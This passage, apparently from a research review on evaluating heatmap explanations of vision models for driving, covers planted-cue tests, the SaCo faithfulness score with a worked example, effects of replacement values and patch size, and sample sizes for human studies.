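The methods also mark the cue in normal models, which ignore it, so some of their apparent success in the columns for the reliant models is a false alarm, even though guided backpropagation seems to work especially well there. For dog breeds, the plain gradient marked the tag slightly better in a model that ignored it than in one that relied on it. All four methods struggled to reveal the cue when it was a blurred background, which has no visible outline.

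Clark and colleagues reached a similar result with more training runs. They added a translucent watermark to 80% of dog pictures and 20% of cat pictures, to half of each, or to none. They trained 25 networks in each setting, using five seeds and five splits of the data. The networks from the 80/20 setting used the watermark. Their chance of ranking a random dog picture above a random cat picture fell from 92% to 79% when the watermark became equally common in both classes.

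The heatmaps barely reflected this. In all three settings, the watermarked area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was visible and about the average when it was not. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance, while whether it had been informative in training (80/20 compared with half and half) explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge filter, which does not use the network, also highlighted the watermark.

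Clark and colleagues then reversed the number coding, so that dark pixels, not bright ones, had high values. The pictures looked the same and the new networks were about as accurate, but two of the five methods gave the watermark less importance than they gave the same area without a watermark. Those two methods' heatmaps must have depended heavily on the pixel values themselves.

The experiment is somewhat weaker evidence against the methods than it looks. A network trained with an uninformative watermark may still need to process the watermark to see the animal underneath, so a method that gives it some importance isn't necessarily wrong. The five methods tested also didn't include Grad-CAM, occlusion or RISE. But for driving, the result adds to the concern that bright, sharp-edged objects light up in a heatmap whether or not the model uses them.

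A cue can also mislead a model by its absence. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier trained on pictures of sheep with a red square in the corner. It often mistook sheep without the square for cows. Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, because the missing square had no pixels to highlight. Each test scene should therefore appear both with and without the marker, and the score should be the difference between reliant and control models on the same scenes.

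Researchers disagree about how discouraging these results are. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) finds that some post-hoc explanations may reveal cues the user doesn't know about, and offers a score that works for every type of explanation.

*CADET* (2026) looks for unwanted cues in finished driving planners without planting any. It identifies parts of the scene that a planner depends on but that, judging by the geometry, can't physically affect the car, such as the front of a building. An advantage is that this tests the planner as it is. However, geometry doesn't always show which cues are unwanted, because something can be informative without being in the car's way. A school building, for example, can suggest that children may be near.

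### Measuring faithfulness for continuous outputs

Deletion curves suit class probabilities better than angles and speeds. The Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo), from Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, can compare all three tasks, because it checks only whether the more important regions have the larger effects:

1. Rank the pixels by importance and divide them into K groups of equal size.
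2. Replace one group at a time, restoring the others, and record how much the output changes.
3. For each pair of groups, take the difference in their importance. Make it positive if the group with more importance had at least as large an effect, and negative otherwise.
4. Add up these signed differences and divide by the sum of their absolute values.

The result, F, lies between −1 and 1, and a ranking unrelated to the effects averages 0. The original version measures the fall in the probability of the predicted class. Chen and Nordling (2026), in *Explaining RhythmFormer*, adapted it for a network that estimates a person's pulse from video of the face. Their measure of the effect is the average absolute difference between the original output and the output after replacement. For steering, it is the change in the angle:

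effect of group i = |f(x) − f(x with group i replaced)|

Both outputs come from the model, so a human driver's angle doesn't enter the score. Suppose four groups have these values:

| Group | Average importance | Change in steering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 3.0° |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.5° |
| 3 | 0.15 | 1.0° |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.2° |

Five of the six pairs are in the right order, and their differences in importance add up to 0.20 + 0.35 + 0.45 + 0.25 + 0.10 = 1.35. Groups 2 and 3 are in the wrong order, and their difference is 0.15. So F = (1.35 − 0.15) ÷ (1.35 + 0.15) = 0.80. Doubling every change in steering would leave F the same, so F can also be used to compare a steering model with one that predicts speed.

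Replacing one group at a time avoids a problem with deletion curves, where the effect of a late group depends on everything already removed. But when two groups are substitutes, such as a pedestrian and a red light that would each stop the car, replacing only one doesn't reveal its importance. SaCo also doesn't account for the size of the effects, and it is undefined for a uniform heatmap, where every difference in importance is zero.

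Wu and colleagues found it hard to distinguish some advanced methods from random heatmaps using common faithfulness scores, but could do so using SaCo. SaCo's rankings correlated at only 0.18 to 0.22 with those of four other scores, which correlated with one another at 0.48 on average. SaCo may measure something the others miss, but low correlations alone don't show which score is right.

Chen and Nordling used eight groups and obtained median faithfulness scores between 0.84 and 0.92 for four explanation methods on 141 video clips. A few frames can change a single clip's score substantially. One clip scored −0.53 with the best method, and replacing six of its 160 frames, in which the person rubs an eye, raised the score to 0.76. Across clips, faithfulness had almost no correlation with the error in heart rate (at most 0.04 in absolute value), so accuracy can't be used as a measure of faithfulness.

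### Replacement values and patch size

SaCo and deletion curves both depend on what replaces the removed pixels. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that this happens even in a linear model. For example, a model with two pixels, x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.1, might output x₁ + 3x₂. Setting a pixel to zero lowers the output by 0.9 for the first pixel and 0.3 for the second, so a deletion test favours methods that rank the first higher, such as integrated gradients. Adding random noise with an average of 0.5 instead changes the output by an average of 0.5 for the first pixel and 1.5 for the second, so the test favours methods that rank the second higher, such as the plain gradient.

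On ResNet-50, the ranking of more than 15 explanation methods by deletion also varied greatly with what replaced the deleted pixels. Picard and colleagues found that none of the usual replacements both removed the information and kept the image natural. Insertion gave steadier rankings, but 80% of its score came from very unnatural images. They propose generating a replacement image that produces no activity in the network's second-to-last layer. This balances the two goals better for one network, but in a study comparing architectures, each network would have its own replacement image and therefore a different test.

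In the breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues, replacing patches with black barely separated Grad-CAM from a random ranking. Grad-CAM's lead in the deletion score was 0.077 with white patches and 0.153 with patches set to the darkest value in the scan, which is close to the 0.176 from removing patches inside the transformer.

*Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports that replacing parts of an image with a simple colour can also make an explanation method miss an important region if the new colour resembles the old one. In a picture of a sticking plaster, the method failed to identify the plaster as the most important region with any of eight simple replacements. A grey patch would similarly hide little of a grey road.

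No replacement is neutral, so the best protection is to choose one in advance and then repeat the test with another. *MambaLIFT* (2026), for example, fixed its settings on separate images, named the average colour as the main replacement in advance, and then repeated the comparison with blurred pixels. A study cannot reliably rank two architectures whose order changes with the replacement.

Patch size also matters, because larger patches favour heatmaps that mark large objects over those that mark small ones. A distant traffic light might cover 8 × 8 pixels, only 2% of a 56 × 56 patch, so the effect of removing that patch may come from a car beside the light. With 8 × 8 patches, the light gets its own patch, but a nearby van spans dozens of them, and removing any one barely changes the output.

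Patch size can also bias the comparison between architectures. Many vision transformers divide an image into squares of 16 × 16 pixels, so a patch that lines up with this grid removes whole squares, while a shifted patch removes parts of several. For images of 224 × 224 pixels, patches of 32 × 32 line up with both this grid and the 7 × 7 grid in the last layer of a ResNet. The 49 patches divide evenly into seven groups of seven for SaCo. Repeating the test at 16 × 16 would show whether the results depend on patch size.

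### Testing with people

Faithfulness scores can't replace human tests. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that three such scores, including deletion and insertion, were poor predictors of how much heatmaps helped people.

A useful task has a right answer that the researchers can check. Participants could see a street scene, the model's decision and a heatmap, then judge whether the decision is right. They could also predict whether the car would still brake if the pedestrian were gone, which the researchers can check by editing the pedestrian out of the image and rerunning the model. This prediction tests whether people understand the model rather than the traffic. Some participants should see no heatmap and others a heatmap from a different scene, because any colourful picture might make people more careful.

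A planted cue also provides a right answer. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some classifiers relied on a planted cue, and some participants were warned that such cues were possible. Whether or not people were warned, the defective classifiers got a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad heatmaps, so the heatmaps made people hesitate but didn't lead them to reject the model. The median fell to 2 only when people were warned and saw an explanation that measured the influence of named concepts.

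The number of participants depends on the smallest difference worth finding. If everyone rates both kinds of heatmap, the usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% level is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ δ²

where s is the standard deviation, across people, of the difference between their two average ratings. Suppose s is 0.5 points on the 1-to-5 scale:

| True difference in rating | Participants needed |
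|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8 |
| 0.30 | 22 |
| 0.22 | 41 |
| 0.10 | 196 |

An exact calculation adds about two people to each row. The third row is the gain that Zhang's group measured for the objectification branch in the CROCODILE experiment, using five raters. With five people and the same s, a study would usually detect only differences of about 0.8 points or more. Even if all five preferred the same model, the probability of this happening by chance would be 2 × (½)⁵ = 6%, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

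Showing the same five people more scenes doesn't solve this. With n people and m scenes, the variance of the average difference is

s² ÷ n + w² ÷ m + e² ÷ (nm)

where w is how much the difference varies between scenes and e is the remaining noise in a single comparison. Here s covers only lasting differences in taste. With s = 0.5, w = 0.6 and e = 1, five people and 100 scenes give a standard error of 0.24. Ten times as many scenes lower it only to 0.22, but ten times as many people lower it to 0.09.

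A study needs more people if they judge whether decisions are right than if they rate heatmaps, because each judgement is only a yes or no. To detect a rise from 60% to 70% in the share of errors that people catch, a study needs about 353 independent judgements per condition. Answers from the same person tend to be alike, so the study needs more judgements when each person gives several. If each person judges 20 wrong decisions and their answers have a correlation of 0.05, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, to about 690 judgements from 35 people per condition.

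Testing all 108 combinations of task, architecture, loss and explanation method this way would take nearly 3,800 people. It is more practical to compute SaCo and the planted-cue score for all 108, and run the human test only on the smaller design with two values per factor. Each participant should see heatmaps from several training runs, so that the result doesn't depend on one unusual run.
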